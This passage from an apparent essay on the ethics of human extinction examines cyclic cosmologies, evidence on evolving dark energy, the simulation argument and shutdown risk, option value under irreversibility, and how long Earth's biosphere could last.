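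The figure of 1,000V assumes that the other cycles would have gone differently if ours had. But some of them may lie in the past, where we can't cause anything. If all the cycles match because they began in the same state and follow the same laws, our choice may be only evidence of what happens in the others. An evidential decision theorist can still count all 1,000 cycles, but a causal decision theorist may count only one. If time were literally a circle, there would also be only one cycle to count, because the "next" time we faced the choice would be this same occasion.

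Exact recurrence also multiplies the value of everything else we might do. If preventing a pandemic does a million times as much good as building a library, it still does a million times as much when both happen in each of 1,000 cycles. So someone convinced of exact recurrence has a reason to take all her choices more seriously, but no reason to give preventing extinction a higher priority.

### Penrose's succession of aeons

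The physicist Roger Penrose has proposed a model called conformal cyclic cosmology. Gurzadyan and Penrose (2015) explain in *CCC and the Fermi paradox* that everything from our Big Bang to the endlessly expanding future is one "aeon" in an unending series. The remote future of each aeon becomes the Big Bang of the next, without the universe ever contracting.

Penrose argues that a cold, almost empty far future can become a hot, dense Big Bang because measuring size requires particles with mass. Clocks need such particles, since no time passes for a particle moving at the speed of light, and without clocks distances can't be defined either. If only massless particles remain at the end of an aeon, nothing physical distinguishes a huge, cold universe from a tiny, hot one. Both have the same pattern of possible light rays, so the equations can join one smoothly to the other.

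The cyclic model requires the masses of all particles to effectively vanish in the far future, which *The cosmological inflation inside the cyclic model of the universe* (2026) lists among the model's commonly discussed problems. Electrons make this requirement hard to meet because they have mass and physicists know of no way for all of them to disappear.

Later aeons would be broadly similar to ours, with galaxies and stars, so life could presumably arise in them. Unusually for a cyclic model, something could also pass from one aeon to the next. Collisions between enormous black holes send out bursts of gravitational waves, and Gurzadyan and Penrose calculate that bursts from the previous aeon would leave rings in our cosmic microwave background within which the temperature varies less than usual. Several collisions in the same cluster of galaxies would leave concentric rings. They count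 1,134 points in data from the Planck satellite that are each the centre of at least three such rings.

An independent group confirmed the main features of the earlier ring data but argued that standard cosmology could produce them too. Penrose and other colleagues later reported "Hawking points", circular spots that get warmer towards the middle, where the energy of black holes that evaporated in the previous aeon would have emerged in ours. *Scalar-Field Singularities and Cyclic Cosmology in Brans-Dicke Theory* (2026) reports that the spots' amplitude is more than ten times that of typical variations, but calls their identification as Hawking points tentative. *Cosmology and Philosophy* (2025) says that one could just as easily regard the circles as noise. Because the map contains so many random fluctuations, anyone who finds a striking pattern in it also has to show that chance would seldom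 produce one.

Gurzadyan and Penrose even consider messages between civilisations in successive aeons, though they admit that these ideas may seem far-fetched. Radio waves could cross into the next aeon if their wavelength were long enough to avoid scattering in its hot early stages. Communication would go only one way, since nothing can travel back. A signal sent equally in all directions would need something like the energy in a galaxy's magnetic field, but the senders could save energy by aiming at regions where they expected life. They might send a warning, or their own genetic code in the hope that somebody would reconstruct them.

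### Universes that bounce

In the 1930s the American physicist Richard Tolman studied universes that expand, collapse and expand again. He found that they can't repeat in a regular way, because entropy, a measure of disorder, keeps increasing. Each cycle inherits the entropy of the one before, so it lasts longer. The cycles get shorter going back in time, so the series must have had a beginning. Black holes are a further problem, because they would survive from one cycle to the next, and a collapse would crush them together and make the following Big Bang extremely uneven.

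Steinhardt and Turok, in *A Cyclic Model of the Universe*, proposed that dark energy clears away this debris. Accelerated expansion spreads the old matter, entropy and black holes so thinly that almost none is left in any one place. The universe then contracts, and new matter and radiation form at the bounce. *Cosmic Evolution in a Cyclic Universe* explains that the total entropy still grows, but the entropy density in any region an observer could see goes through the same changes in every cycle.

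An early version of the theory, the ekpyrotic model, explained the Big Bang as a collision between two sheets in a higher-dimensional space. Its name comes from the Stoics' word for the fire that consumes the world. Sutter writes that detailed measurements of the microwave background fit inflation but not this model.

*Entropy, Black Holes, and the New Cyclic Universe* (Ijjas and Steinhardt 2021) describes a newer version that needs no extra dimensions or violent crunch. A single energy field acts as dark energy for a time and then causes a slow contraction. Distances shrink by only a factor of about two, so black holes stay far apart. But the Hubble radius, the distance across which parts of the universe can influence each other, shrinks from billions of light-years to far less than the width of an atom. Each resulting tiny patch is very smooth. At the bounce, the field's energy turns into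 hot matter and radiation, and the patch expands into something like the universe we observe.

Space grows by an enormous factor in each cycle and shrinks only slightly, so almost nothing from one cycle reaches observers in later ones. Ijjas and Steinhardt calculate that everything within our Hubble radius came from a region that, one cycle earlier, was about 0.04 millimetres across. We would have any chance of finding a black hole from that cycle nearby today only if it had been inside that region. They conclude that observers could not tell one cycle from another by observing their surroundings.

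In this model, the conditions that allowed life here return after every bounce. How soon "something like humanity" returns depends on how closely it must resemble us. If intelligent life arises in most regions the size of the observable universe, it will probably arise again in the next cycle. But if we follow one such region per cycle, Tegmark's count of possible arrangements implies that an exact duplicate of ours would take about 2^(10^115) cycles to appear.

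Steinhardt and Turok assume infinite space, and Ijjas and Steinhardt need it for the cycles to go back for ever. Infinite space very probably contains duplicates of Earth already, so these models add little to the case against uniqueness. But they do imply that civilisations will keep arising long after the last star of the present cycle has burned out.

The model is also hard to test because nothing passes between cycles. *The cosmological inflation inside the cyclic model of the universe* reports one prediction, that such a universe would leave practically no detectable gravitational waves in the microwave background. Finding these waves would be strong evidence against the model, but continuing to find none would support it only weakly, because many models of inflation also predict waves too faint to detect.

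Physicists also disagree about whether the cycles could go back for ever. Kinney (2026), in *Geodesic Completeness in General Cosmological Scenarios*, argues that they could not in Ijjas and Steinhardt's model. A spaceship drifting freely through a universe that expands on average gradually slows relative to its surroundings, so the further back we trace its path, the faster it was moving. As its speed approaches that of light, its clock runs ever more slowly, and its entire past adds up to a finite time by that clock. Kinney concludes that the path must have had an edge, where something other than endless cycling took place.

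Ijjas and Steinhardt maintain that, with a suitable energy field, such paths could go back without limit. *Geodesically complete cyclic cosmologies and entropy* (2023) accepts the argument for universes that grow by the same factor in every cycle, but denies that it applies to cyclic universes in general. The dispute matters for whether there were infinitely many civilisations before us, but has little bearing on whether there will be others after us, since a series of cycles can have a first cycle and no last one.

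### Poincaré recurrence

In his notebooks, Nietzsche argued that a finite amount of force, acting for an infinite time, must go through the same arrangement again and again. The German philosopher Georg Simmel refuted this with three wheels. Suppose they start together, and the first turns once a minute, the second twice a minute and the third 1/π times a minute. The first two are both back at their starting positions after each whole minute and at no other time. The third is never at its starting position then, because no whole number of minutes gives it a whole number of turns, so the three wheels never repeat their starting arrangement.

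But they come close. After 22 minutes the third wheel is about one degree from its mark, and after 355 minutes it is less than a hundredth of a degree away. In 1890 the French mathematician Henri Poincaré proved that something similar holds for any system that obeys classical mechanics and stays within a limited range of positions and speeds. From almost any starting state, it will return as close as you like to that state, again and again. Gas released from a corner of a sealed box will one day gather in the corner again, though the wait is far longer than the age of the universe.

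An expanding universe isn't a sealed box, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But if dark energy stays constant, each observer has a horizon, and nothing beyond it can ever reach her. Some physicists think the region inside has only finitely many quantum states, in which case it would behave much like the box. Lisa Dyson, Matthew Kleban and Leonard Susskind explored this possibility in 2002. The recurrence time would be roughly 10^(10^122) years.

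Between returns, the region would spend nearly all its time in equilibrium, which would erase every record of earlier events, so nothing could pass from one civilisation to the next. Life would arise again, sometimes in nearly the same form. But even a close return would differ slightly from the original, and small differences grow, so a history that began almost like ours could soon take another course. Poincaré's theorem is the nearest that mathematics comes to supporting Nietzsche, but the recurrence it describes is varied.

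There is no observational evidence for such recurrences, and the idea faces the problem of Boltzmann brains, which are isolated brains formed by chance fluctuations. Small fluctuations are vastly more common than large ones, so for every planet of people that formed by chance there would be an immense number of these brains. The theory would therefore give us reason to doubt the evidence for it.

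### Is dark energy fading?

Penrose's model requires the universe to expand forever, Poincaré recurrence requires dark energy to stay constant, and the bouncing models require expansion to give way eventually to contraction. So it matters for all three whether dark energy changes, and astronomers now have some evidence that it does.

The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a survey based at a telescope in Arizona, is mapping almost 50 million galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe made galaxies slightly more likely to be a certain distance apart. By measuring how large that distance appears at different times in the past, astronomers can work out how fast the universe was expanding. Berkeley Lab (2025), which manages the project, announced that the standard model of cosmology is hard to reconcile with the first three years of data combined with other observations, and that a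 model in which dark energy changes over time fits them well.

The strength of the evidence depends on which data one combines with DESI's. EPFL, a Swiss university in the project, reports 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations across different combinations, short of the five that physicists require to announce a discovery. *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) reports that when DESI's data are combined with only the microwave background, the figure rose from 2.6 in the first year's data to 3.1 in the three-year data. The higher figures come from adding supernovae, exploding stars whose brightness shows how far away they are.

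Supernovae are also the weakest part of the case. Gialamas (2026) reports in *Evolving dark energy after DESI* that he and his colleagues removed the 194 nearest supernovae from a sample of 1,829. With the full sample and DESI's first-year data, allowing dark energy to change improved the fit by 12.9 points on a standard scale. Without the nearest supernovae, it improved the fit by only 0.9, less than the roughly two points that two extra adjustable numbers normally gain by chance. Either astronomers have slightly misjudged the nearby supernovae, or dark energy began to weaken so recently that only nearby ones show it. The test can't distinguish these explanations. But the three-year DESI data favour a change even without any supernovae.

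Other results from 2026 are mixed. *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 joint power spectrum and bispectrum analysis* (2026) studied how galaxies cluster in the first-year data and found no significant sign that dark energy is changing, but with large uncertainties. Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, reports on a catalogue that points to a change. The Dark Energy Survey's final results don't quite fit the standard model either, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026). Turyshev (2026), in *Dark Energy After DESI DR2*, describes the overall mismatch as mild and sets out how accurately astronomers would have to calibrate supernovae to support stronger claims.

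Experts remain divided over the DESI result. In Schilling (2026), *Dark energy could be fading*, the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans says she is very convinced by it. The cosmologist George Efstathiou cites the team's estimate of a 1 in 50,000 chance of a fluke and says he is even more confident that their interpretation is wrong.

Even if dark energy is weakening, the universe needn't collapse. If dark energy faded to nothing in a flat universe, gravity would keep slowing the expansion but never stop it. The expansion can reverse only if the total energy density falls to zero, and since matter always contributes a positive amount, dark energy's density would have to become negative.

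Gialamas examines a model in which this can happen. The energy field behaves like a ball that rested near the top of a hill for billions of years and only recently began to roll. If the field's energy at the bottom is negative, the universe eventually stops expanding and collapses. Given the data and his starting assumptions, the probability of collapse is 93.8%. But that figure holds only within this model, which needs an unexplained and extraordinarily precise starting position. In the version of the model that fits the data best, expansion never reverses. Simpler descriptions of changing dark energy also do better when models are penalized for having more adjustable quantities.

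Gialamas can't say when a collapse would begin. *The Lifespan of our Universe* (2025) uses a different model and puts the end about 20 billion years from now. A collapse that late would not affect a civilisation that lasts a billion years, but it would cut short one that could otherwise live among the stars for trillions. Schilling calls a collapse a "remote possibility", which seems fair.

Pearson (2026), in *We might finally know what came before the Big Bang*, connects forecasts of the universe's end with the idea that it began in a bounce. But a collapse wouldn't show that anything comes afterwards. Ijjas and Steinhardt's model needs a slow contraction that stops early, while in Gialamas's model the field gains energy and the universe keeps collapsing. The measurements could do more to rule cycles out than to support them. Both Penrose's model and Poincaré recurrence require expansion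 to last for ever, which it won't if dark energy becomes negative.

### Do later civilisations make up for our loss?

Suppose one of these models is right and civilisations will flourish in later cycles. If nothing we do affects whether the next cycle begins or who lives in it, these civilisations belong to the background population. They cancel out when we compare our survival with our extinction, however many there are and however well they live. The loss from our extinction is still V, the whole value of our own future. Comparing the outcomes one location at a time gives the same answer even if the cycles never end.

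If your house burns down, an insurance payment makes up for some of the loss, because you receive it only if there is a fire. Your salary doesn't, because you would have received it anyway. In the same way, later civilisations could make up for our extinction only if they existed because we had died out.

According to Moynihan, many people in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries assumed that for every populated planet destroyed, another grows, so the universe never loses any value overall. If that were true, an impartial person could reasonably be unconcerned about our extinction. Halley's returning peoples also depended on the disasters, since they could hardly repopulate an Earth that was never emptied. (Whether Earth could really produce new intelligent life after us is a separate question.) These older views of nature gave some basis for a lack of concern, but modern cyclic models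 don't, because in them the next cycle comes whether or not we survive.

If astronomers found proof of a flourishing civilisation in the *previous* cycle, few people would conclude that our extinction now mattered less. A later civilisation may still seem to restore what was lost, but if we can't influence either one, it's hard to see why the later one should make up for our loss when the earlier one doesn't.

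Someone who wants only that intelligent life never disappear for good would have one fewer reason to prevent extinction if time were cyclic, because intelligent life would return. An average utilitarian would also have to consider later cycles, because they affect the average that our descendants would raise or lower.

The cancellation fails if we can affect what comes later, which Penrose's model allows. Suppose our descendants could send a warning with a 1% chance of saving one civilisation in the next aeon from destroying itself, and that civilisation's future was also worth V. Our survival would then be worth 1.01V. The possibility of harm would reduce this value, since a signal could also carry instructions for a weapon.

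## Extinction if we might be living in a simulation

In a cyclic universe, the next civilisation arises whether or not we survive, so it can't make up for losing us. This might be different if our world is a computer simulation, because whoever runs it could restart it if we died out. The stakes could also change if the simulation is too short for us to have much of a future to lose, or if many copies of it are running at once.

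### The simulation argument

Bostrom published the simulation argument in 2003. He assumes that a mind doesn't need a brain, so a computer that carried out the right processes would be conscious. Greene writes in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* that most philosophers of mind agree. Greene also repeats a conservative estimate that an advanced computer could run the whole of human history a million times every second. A civilisation with such computers could produce far more ancestor simulations than there are original histories. If there are 999 simulations for each original, and the people inside can't tell the difference, someone with experiences like ours has a 99.9% chance of living in one.

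Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true:

- almost all civilisations die out before they can run ancestor simulations
- almost all civilisations that could run them choose not to
- we are almost certainly living in one.

He sees no strong reason to favour any of these, and Greene interprets him as putting the chance that we live in a simulation at about one in three. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* cites a later estimate of about 20% from Bostrom and one of about 25% from the philosopher David Chalmers.

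The argument can alarm even people who are sure our world is real. Saad (2023) points out in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* that if simulations are rare because civilisations generally die out first, then ours will probably die out fairly soon too.

### Disputes about the argument

*The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* defends the possibility that civilisations choose not to run ancestor simulations. Simulated people could run simulations of their own, and so on, but every layer relies on the computers at the bottom. Too many layers could overload those computers and end the worlds that depend on them. People in a lower layer might also switch off a simulation above them to protect themselves. No civilisation can be sure that it is at the bottom, so each has a selfish reason not to run simulations.

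Humans have taken great risks with nuclear weapons and the climate, so one might doubt that advanced civilisations would be so careful. But the paper argues that those dangers persist largely because nobody can remove them alone, whereas anyone can decide not to run a simulation.

But nearly every civilisation would have to make that decision. If 999 in every thousand run no simulations and the other runs a million, there are still a thousand simulated histories for each original. Saad adds that simulations would eventually become cheap enough for small groups to run, so a civilisation would need central control or almost universal obedience to prevent them.

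Another weakness of the usual argument is that it relies on what we know about computers. If we live in a simulation, the computers we have studied may be a poor guide to the ones outside it. Carlsmith prefers a version that doesn't need this evidence. Suppose that most people of our general kind live in simulations. The details of your life, such as which books are on your shelf, are about as likely inside a simulation as outside one, so they give you no reason to think you are an exception. This version implies only that we shouldn't be confident both that most people like us live in simulations and that we ourselves don't. It leaves open how many simulations there are.

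The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that we should be almost certain that we live in a simulation. He reasons that if ours is an original history, our descendants may well run huge numbers of simulations. The expected number of simulations per original history is therefore high, so we are probably in one. Carlsmith replies that we needn't accept that the expected number is high if ours is an original history.

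For example, suppose you think it equally likely that there are no simulations and that there are 999 for each original history, so you expect about 500 on average. Learning that your own history was an original would be strong evidence against simulations, because hardly anyone in a universe full of them lives in an original. The probability that simulations exist would fall from 50% to 0.1%, and the expected number from 500 to about one. Before you learned this, your chance of living in a simulation was only about 50%.

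### A world with no long future

Simulating a civilisation spread across the galaxy would take enormous computing power. Tomasik (2016) points out in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* that simulating a planet-sized computer would probably take another planet-sized computer. So if we live in a simulation, it will probably end before our descendants reach other stars, even if they avoid every pandemic and asteroid.

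Let *p* be the probability that our history is an original, V the value of our future if it is, and *v* the much smaller value of our future if it isn't. The expected loss from extinction is then

pV + (1 − p)v.

If *p* is 75%, as on Chalmers's figure, the expected loss is at least three-quarters of V. If V is a quadrillion lives, even a *p* of 0.1% gives an expected loss of a trillion lives, over a hundred times the eight billion people alive today. The lost future would matter less than the deaths of those eight billion only if *p* were below about one in 125,000.

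Tomasik quotes a remark by Michael Vassar that makes the same point. If you think you are Napoleon, and everyone else who thinks they are Napoleon is in a mental institution, you should still act like Napoleon, because a great deal depends on what you do if you are right.

### Would anyone start us again?

Pablo Stafforini proposed the restart argument in a post on the utilitarian forum Felicifia that first led Tomasik to think about the subject. Stafforini goes through Bostrom's three possibilities. If humanity is bound to die out soon, there is little point in trying to prevent it. If we live in a simulation, the simulators will plausibly restart it soon after we kill ourselves. Extinction is about as bad as utilitarians suppose only if advanced civilisations never run ancestor simulations. Stafforini concludes that anyone who thinks our descendants might run such simulations should regard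 extinction as "much less serious than you thought it was".

Even if every step of the argument is right, it reduces the expected loss only modestly. If the three possibilities are equally likely and extinction causes no loss in two of them, the expected loss is still a third of V, or more than 300 trillion lives. It's also doubtful that, if most civilisations die young, extinction causes no loss. If they die through carelessness, a careful one could still survive, and it would have as much to gain from surviving as ever.

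The claim about restarting is more interesting, because a restart would happen only if we died out. Its value is therefore part of R, the value that others create in our place. The size of R depends on what the simulators do.

If the simulators run the same program again with the same random numbers, history repeats and ends in the same disaster. People live their lives a second time, but the rerun does not restore the future they lost to the disaster.

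Rerunning the simulation with new random numbers might let humanity avoid extinction, but small differences would soon change who meets whom and which children they have. A totalist wouldn't mind, since other people would live equally good lives, but a grandmother who wants her own grandchildren to grow up would have lost them.

The simulators could also go back to a copy saved just before the disaster and change one thing. Everyone would carry on with their memories and plans intact. This comes closest to undoing extinction, although the people in the first run would still have suffered and died.

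We have little evidence that simulators would do any of this. Greene thinks ancestor simulations are at least as likely to be for research as for entertainment. Researchers who wanted to know what caused the First World War would run a vast number of versions, each with slightly different starting conditions, and look for trends. If humanity died out in one version, they would record that as a result. The other versions would run whether or not that happened, so they couldn't make up for the loss.

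Programmers often restart a faulty program because that is safer than altering it while it runs, but extinction isn't a fault in a program designed to find out what could have happened. Someone who runs a simulation for fun might go back to a saved point, as people do in video games. But a video game character could learn almost nothing about the player's motives from inside the game, and we may be no better able to learn our simulators' motives. They might use the spare computing power for something better than our world, for something worse, or for nothing.

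The restart argument also adds little to the point about short futures, because a restart can recover only what extinction destroyed. If simulated futures are short, extinction in a simulation destroys only *v*. A guaranteed restart that recovered all of it would lower the expected loss from pV + (1 − p)v to pV. With *p* at 75% and *v* a millionth of V, the reduction is less than one part in a million. Restarts matter much only if simulated civilisations would otherwise last about as long as original ones, which is unlikely given the computing power required.

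### When short-term help multiplies

So far *p* has been a fixed number, but it may depend on how large the future is. A civilisation that fills a galaxy with computers can run far more ancestor simulations than one that never leaves its planet. The more there is to win in an original history, the more simulated copies of its early period there may be, and the less likely it is that we are in the original. Tomasik turns this into a formula with five quantities:

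- *N* is the amount of experience that an average civilisation creates once it starts to settle space, in human life-years.
- *E* is the amount of experience on Earth in the next century or two.
- *F* is the fraction of *N* that goes into detailed simulations of planets at our stage.
- *T* is how much more it matters to influence a year of far-future experience, which may be more intense and easier to control.
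- *D* is a discount, because it's harder to help people in the far future than people now.

For each original planet, simulations of planets like it contain FN life-years of experience. Each simulation contains *E* of them, so there are FN/E copies. Suppose that our copies reason exactly as we do, so that whatever we choose, they choose too. An act aimed at the far future pays off only in the original, where it is worth L = NTD. Short-term help works in the original and in every copy, so it is worth S = E(1 + FN/E) = E + FN. The ratio is

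L/S = NTD / (E + FN) = TD / (E/N + F).

As *N* grows, E/N shrinks towards zero and the ratio approaches TD/F. A larger future no longer makes far-future work more important relative to short-term help, because it multiplies the value of both.

Tomasik gets the same ratio if you think of yourself as just one person who doesn't know whether you are in the original. Your chance of being in the original falls as *N* rises, which cancels the growth in what you could achieve there. On the earlier way of thinking, extinction is as bad as ever and helping people now is more valuable, whereas on this one the expected loss from extinction no longer grows with *N*.

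He guesses that *F* is one in a million. This assumes that a ten-thousandth of future experience takes place in ancestor simulations of some kind and that 1% of those cover the period just before a civilisation settles space. He admits that the fraction of computing power spent on such simulations could be close to 100% or below 10^−15. He sets *T* at 10,000, in case a small part of the future is extraordinarily intense, and *D* at one in a thousand.

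| Size of the future (N/E) | Copies per original | L/S with simulations | L/S without simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | about 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 million | 1 | 5 million | 10 million |
| 10^12 | 1 million | 10 million | 10^13 |
| 10^30 | 10^24 | 10 million | 10^31 |

Simulations therefore reduce the advantage of far-future work from a factor of 10^31 to a factor of ten million. Since *TD* is 10 here and *F* can't exceed 1, far-future work is at least about ten times better than short-term help if the future is large, even if civilisations do nothing but simulate planets like ours. Short-term help is better only if the far future is much harder to influence, or much less intense, than Tomasik assumes.

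Preventing extinction does better than other far-future work. Most of the discount *D*, a factor of 100, reflects the chance that later generations will abandon the values we try to pass on. Tomasik mainly wants to reduce suffering and would probably prefer that nobody settled space, but he accepts that this discount may be too harsh for people who want to prevent extinction. Without it, the ratio is a billion. Much of the work to prevent extinction also helps people in the short term. A vaccine that stops a deadly pandemic saves people alive now, in the original and in every copy that runs long enough. His argument is therefore strongest against projects that only have benefits in the far future.

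### What the formula assumes

The result depends on *F* staying the same as the future grows. That is plausible if civilisations value simulations for their own sake and would run more if they could. It is less plausible if they run them for research. Tomasik says, when discussing a different objection, that scientists may need only a limited number of simulations. If each civilisation ran a million copies however much computing power it had, the ratio would be 10^25 with N/E at 10^30, and it would keep growing with *N*.

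Another reply is that the copies of us in original histories still decide the whole future. Perhaps there is a 1% chance that nobody ever runs ancestor simulations. In that case we are certainly in an original history, and with N/E at 10^30, far-future work is 10^31 times as valuable as short-term help. Multiplying by 1% still leaves an advantage of 10^29, so the other 99% seems to hardly matter.

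Tomasik answers that this reply treats you as only one of your copies. If your decision settles what they all do, then in the other 99% of cases your short-term help is repeated 10^24 times, and the ratio is again about ten million. So the reply works for someone who counts only what she herself causes, unless she also accepts the self-indication assumption. That assumption makes a universe with 10^24 times as many people in her position 10^24 times more probable relative to one without simulations, and the ratio is again about ten million.

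The formula also assumes that most simulations of our period end early. Tomasik expects this because the computing power needed for one long simulation could run many short ones instead, and because errors build up over time. If most simulations were long, nearly all simulated experience would come from later periods, *F* would be tiny, and far-future work would regain its huge advantage.

Finally, the copies have to be conscious, and their experiences have to count separately. Someone who doubts that simulated people are conscious has less reason to care about short-term help in simulations, but also less reason to care about the far future, because in the largest futures most minds would run on computers.

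### Shutdown as an existential risk

If we live in a simulation, somebody could switch it off. According to Greene, Bostrom listed this in 2002 as the third most probable cause of human extinction. Saad observes that the risk affects our priorities even if we can't influence it, because a constant annual risk makes us less likely to survive into the distant future. If that risk were one in a million, we could expect about a million more years, and a policy that would otherwise secure a billion years would be worth about a thousandth as much. But the risk exists only if we are in a simulation, so if there is a 75% chance that we aren't, the policy keeps at least three-quarters of its value.

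Shutdown may be less bad than ordinary extinction because a simulation may not have had a vast future to lose, as an original history might. A weaker reason is that the simulators, and perhaps many similar simulations, would carry on. Greene replies that, in an infinite universe, others would also carry on after the end of an original Earth.

Greene thinks two things we might do could lead whoever is running our simulation to shut it down. One is running ancestor simulations of our own. A computer would never finish running a simulation that contained similar computers running their own simulations, and people usually terminate programs that never finish.

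He illustrates the danger with Margaret, who has written a program that simulates millions of versions of her own past. To prevent endless nesting, the program terminates any version in which the simulated Margaret decides to run it. Running it is worth 1 to her if she is the original and −1 if she isn't, and not running it is worth 0. If she decides to run it, the original Margaret probably decided the same, for the same reasons. In that case there are millions of simulated Margarets, and she is almost certainly one of them. Under evidential decision theory, she should therefore not run it. Causal decision theory may give no stable answer, because her confidence that running the program would kill her should rise and fall with her confidence that she will run it.

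Unlike Margaret, we can't be certain that running simulations inside a simulation leads to termination. But the harm of losing the world would far outweigh the benefit of the results. Greene compares this with particle physics. If safety experts had found even a 0.001% chance that the Large Hadron Collider would destroy us, the benefits would have had to be extreme for the work to continue.

The other danger is finding out that we live in a simulation. In 2012 physicists proposed looking for traces of a simulation in high-energy cosmic rays. Greene compares such a test to checking whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette. We would learn very little if the test found nothing, because a good simulation would leave no traces. If it found something, our history would depart from the one that the researchers running the simulation wanted to study, and they may have no reason to keep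 running it.

This depends much more on guessing the simulators' motives. Greene allows that some simulations might exist to find out how people react to discovering they are simulated, and our making that discovery would make such a simulation more useful. Saad notes that other writers deny that knowing we are simulated is dangerous. The economist Robin Hanson has considered how we might please our simulators, but different simulators might like different things.

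The case against running ancestor simulations is stronger, because it depends on limits that every finite computer has. But those limits also make a large future risky. Greene concedes that population growth and exploring other planets would increase the computing our world requires, though he thinks they are less dangerous because the demand would not multiply without end. Even so, settling the galaxy might require more computing power than the simulators were willing to provide. We could reduce that risk only by keeping our civilization small, which would mean giving up most of the future we were trying to protect.

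Saad also considers whether shutdown could be good, as it might be if the future would contain more suffering than happiness. Even then, he warns against trying to hasten it. He compares us to passengers on a slowly leaking ship. Jumping overboard in a life vest may be their best option now, but if they wait, somebody may fix the leak.

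## Irreversibility, second chances and replacement

Arguments for preventing extinction often rely on the fact that nobody can undo it. But permanence alone doesn't make an event terrible. Burning a shopping list is permanent, and people hope the end of smallpox is too. The permanence of extinction matters because the loss lasts, nobody can learn from it, and it closes options whose value we don't yet know.

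### Why permanence matters

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) calls a disaster "endurable" if its victims can recover and "terminal" if they can't. If civilisation could last another billion years, a thousand-year dark age would take away a millionth of that time, and extinction would take away all of it. Bostrom therefore describes even the world wars and the Black Death, though tragic for the people they struck, as "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole.

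He also argues that we can't deal with existential risks by trial and error. People made cars and nuclear reactors safer by studying accidents, but extinction leaves nobody to study it. We need enough foresight to recognise new dangers, and we have to pay for precautions against events that have never happened. Before the first test of an atomic bomb, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they couldn't safely find out by trying. We now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, because nobody could be sure at the time.

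This argument is separate from the point about lasting loss. The dodo is gone for ever, but people learned from its extinction because they outlived it. The argument is also weaker for dangers that have milder versions. Bostrom notes that small meteor strikes help us estimate the risk from large ones.

### What waiting is worth

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out the value of keeping options open in decisions about developing wild land. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) sets out a two-period model. In the first period, a planner can build on a valley or leave it wild, and building is permanent. At the start of the second, she learns what the wild valley is worth.

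Suppose buildings earn 10 in the first period and 60 in the second. The wild valley earns nothing in the first period. In the second, it is worth 100 if a plant there turns out to contain a useful drug, and nothing if it doesn't. The two outcomes are equally likely.

A planner who ignores what she will learn compares averages. In the second period, the wild valley is worth 50 on average and buildings are worth 60, so she expects to build eventually. Building now earns 70 in total and building later earns 60, so she builds now. But if she waits to learn whether the plant is useful, she can keep the valley if it is and build if it isn't. Waiting is then worth (100 + 60)/2 = 80, more than the 70 from building now.

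Let P be the second-period value of preserving the valley, D the second-period value of developing it, and E the average over what she might learn. The option value is

E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D]) = 80 − 60 = 20.

It can't be negative, because choosing with more information is never worse on average. It doesn't depend on any dislike of risk.

In its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, the OECD says this kind of value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. If no news were coming, waiting would be worth only 60. If the planner could demolish the buildings for free, she would build at once and earn 10 + 80 = 90. The model covers all-or-nothing choices, but when people can choose how much to build, irreversibility doesn't always favour waiting.

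Extinction closes off more options than any building does. Suppose a long human future would be worth either 100 or −120, with equal probability, and extinction would be worth 0. If our descendants can't avoid the bad future, survival is worth −10 on average, which is worse than extinction. If they will find out which future they face and can refrain from the bad one, survival is worth 50. If they would avert a bad future only with probability *q*, survival is worth 50 − 60(1 − *q*), which is positive whenever *q* is more than one in six. But in the worst futures, the people in charge may not want to find out, or may not care, so *q* could be lowest where it matters most.

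### Why distant duplicates don't help

If our civilisation dies out, this region stays empty for just as long whether or not duplicates of Earth exist elsewhere. The people on those Earths can't restore the options we lost. A duplicate planner who waited and found the drug can't send it to patients here.

If we could see that 30,000 of a million duplicate civilisations had died out after trying a new technology, we would know that the risk was about 3%. But duplicates are much too far away for us to find out what happened to them.

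If astronomers found the ruins of a hundred civilisations that had all destroyed themselves with the same technology, we could learn from their mistake. So Bostrom's argument about trial and error requires only that we can't observe how other civilisations fared, not that humanity is unique.

The absence of any sign of alien civilisations is evidence mainly that life is rare. It is hardly any evidence that civilisations die young, and so hardly bears on our own prospects. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) calculates how much we should infer from seeing nobody. Depending on the kind of search considered, seeing nobody lowers the paper's median estimate of how long civilisations last by a factor of about two at most. It lowers the median estimate of how often life begins on a suitable planet by a factor of between 7 and 10^37. The second estimate has much more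 room to fall because scientists know far less about the origin of life.

Later cosmic cycles would come whether or not we survived, and we have little reason to expect anyone to restart a simulation for us. But our absence could allow intelligence to evolve again on Earth, or aliens to settle space that we would otherwise have filled.

### Could intelligence evolve on Earth again?

A new intelligent species would need time to evolve, and the Sun limits how much is left. As the Sun brightens, the Earth warms and rocks weather faster, which removes carbon dioxide from the air. Plants may eventually starve for lack of it. In 1982 Lovelock and Whitfield expected this within 100 million years, and in 1992 Caldeira and Kasting raised the estimate to 900 million.

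Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, obtained longer times from a three-dimensional climate model. If weathering responds strongly to temperature, plants such as maize and many grasses run out of carbon dioxide in 1.35 billion years, though hardier plants might last for 1.84 billion. If weathering responds weakly, carbon dioxide stays in the air and heat becomes the limit. The average surface temperature passes 50°C, too hot for most land plants, after 1.68 billion years, and 65°C, too hot for all of them, after 1.87 billion. Zhu, Graham and Abbot (2025), in *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan*, looked for effects that might end land life sooner, and still found that it probably has more than a billion years left.

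Large animals would probably die out before the plants did, since few mammals could live on a planet that averaged 50°C. Even so, a billion years is about fifteen times as long as small mammals took to evolve into humans after the dinosaurs disappeared.

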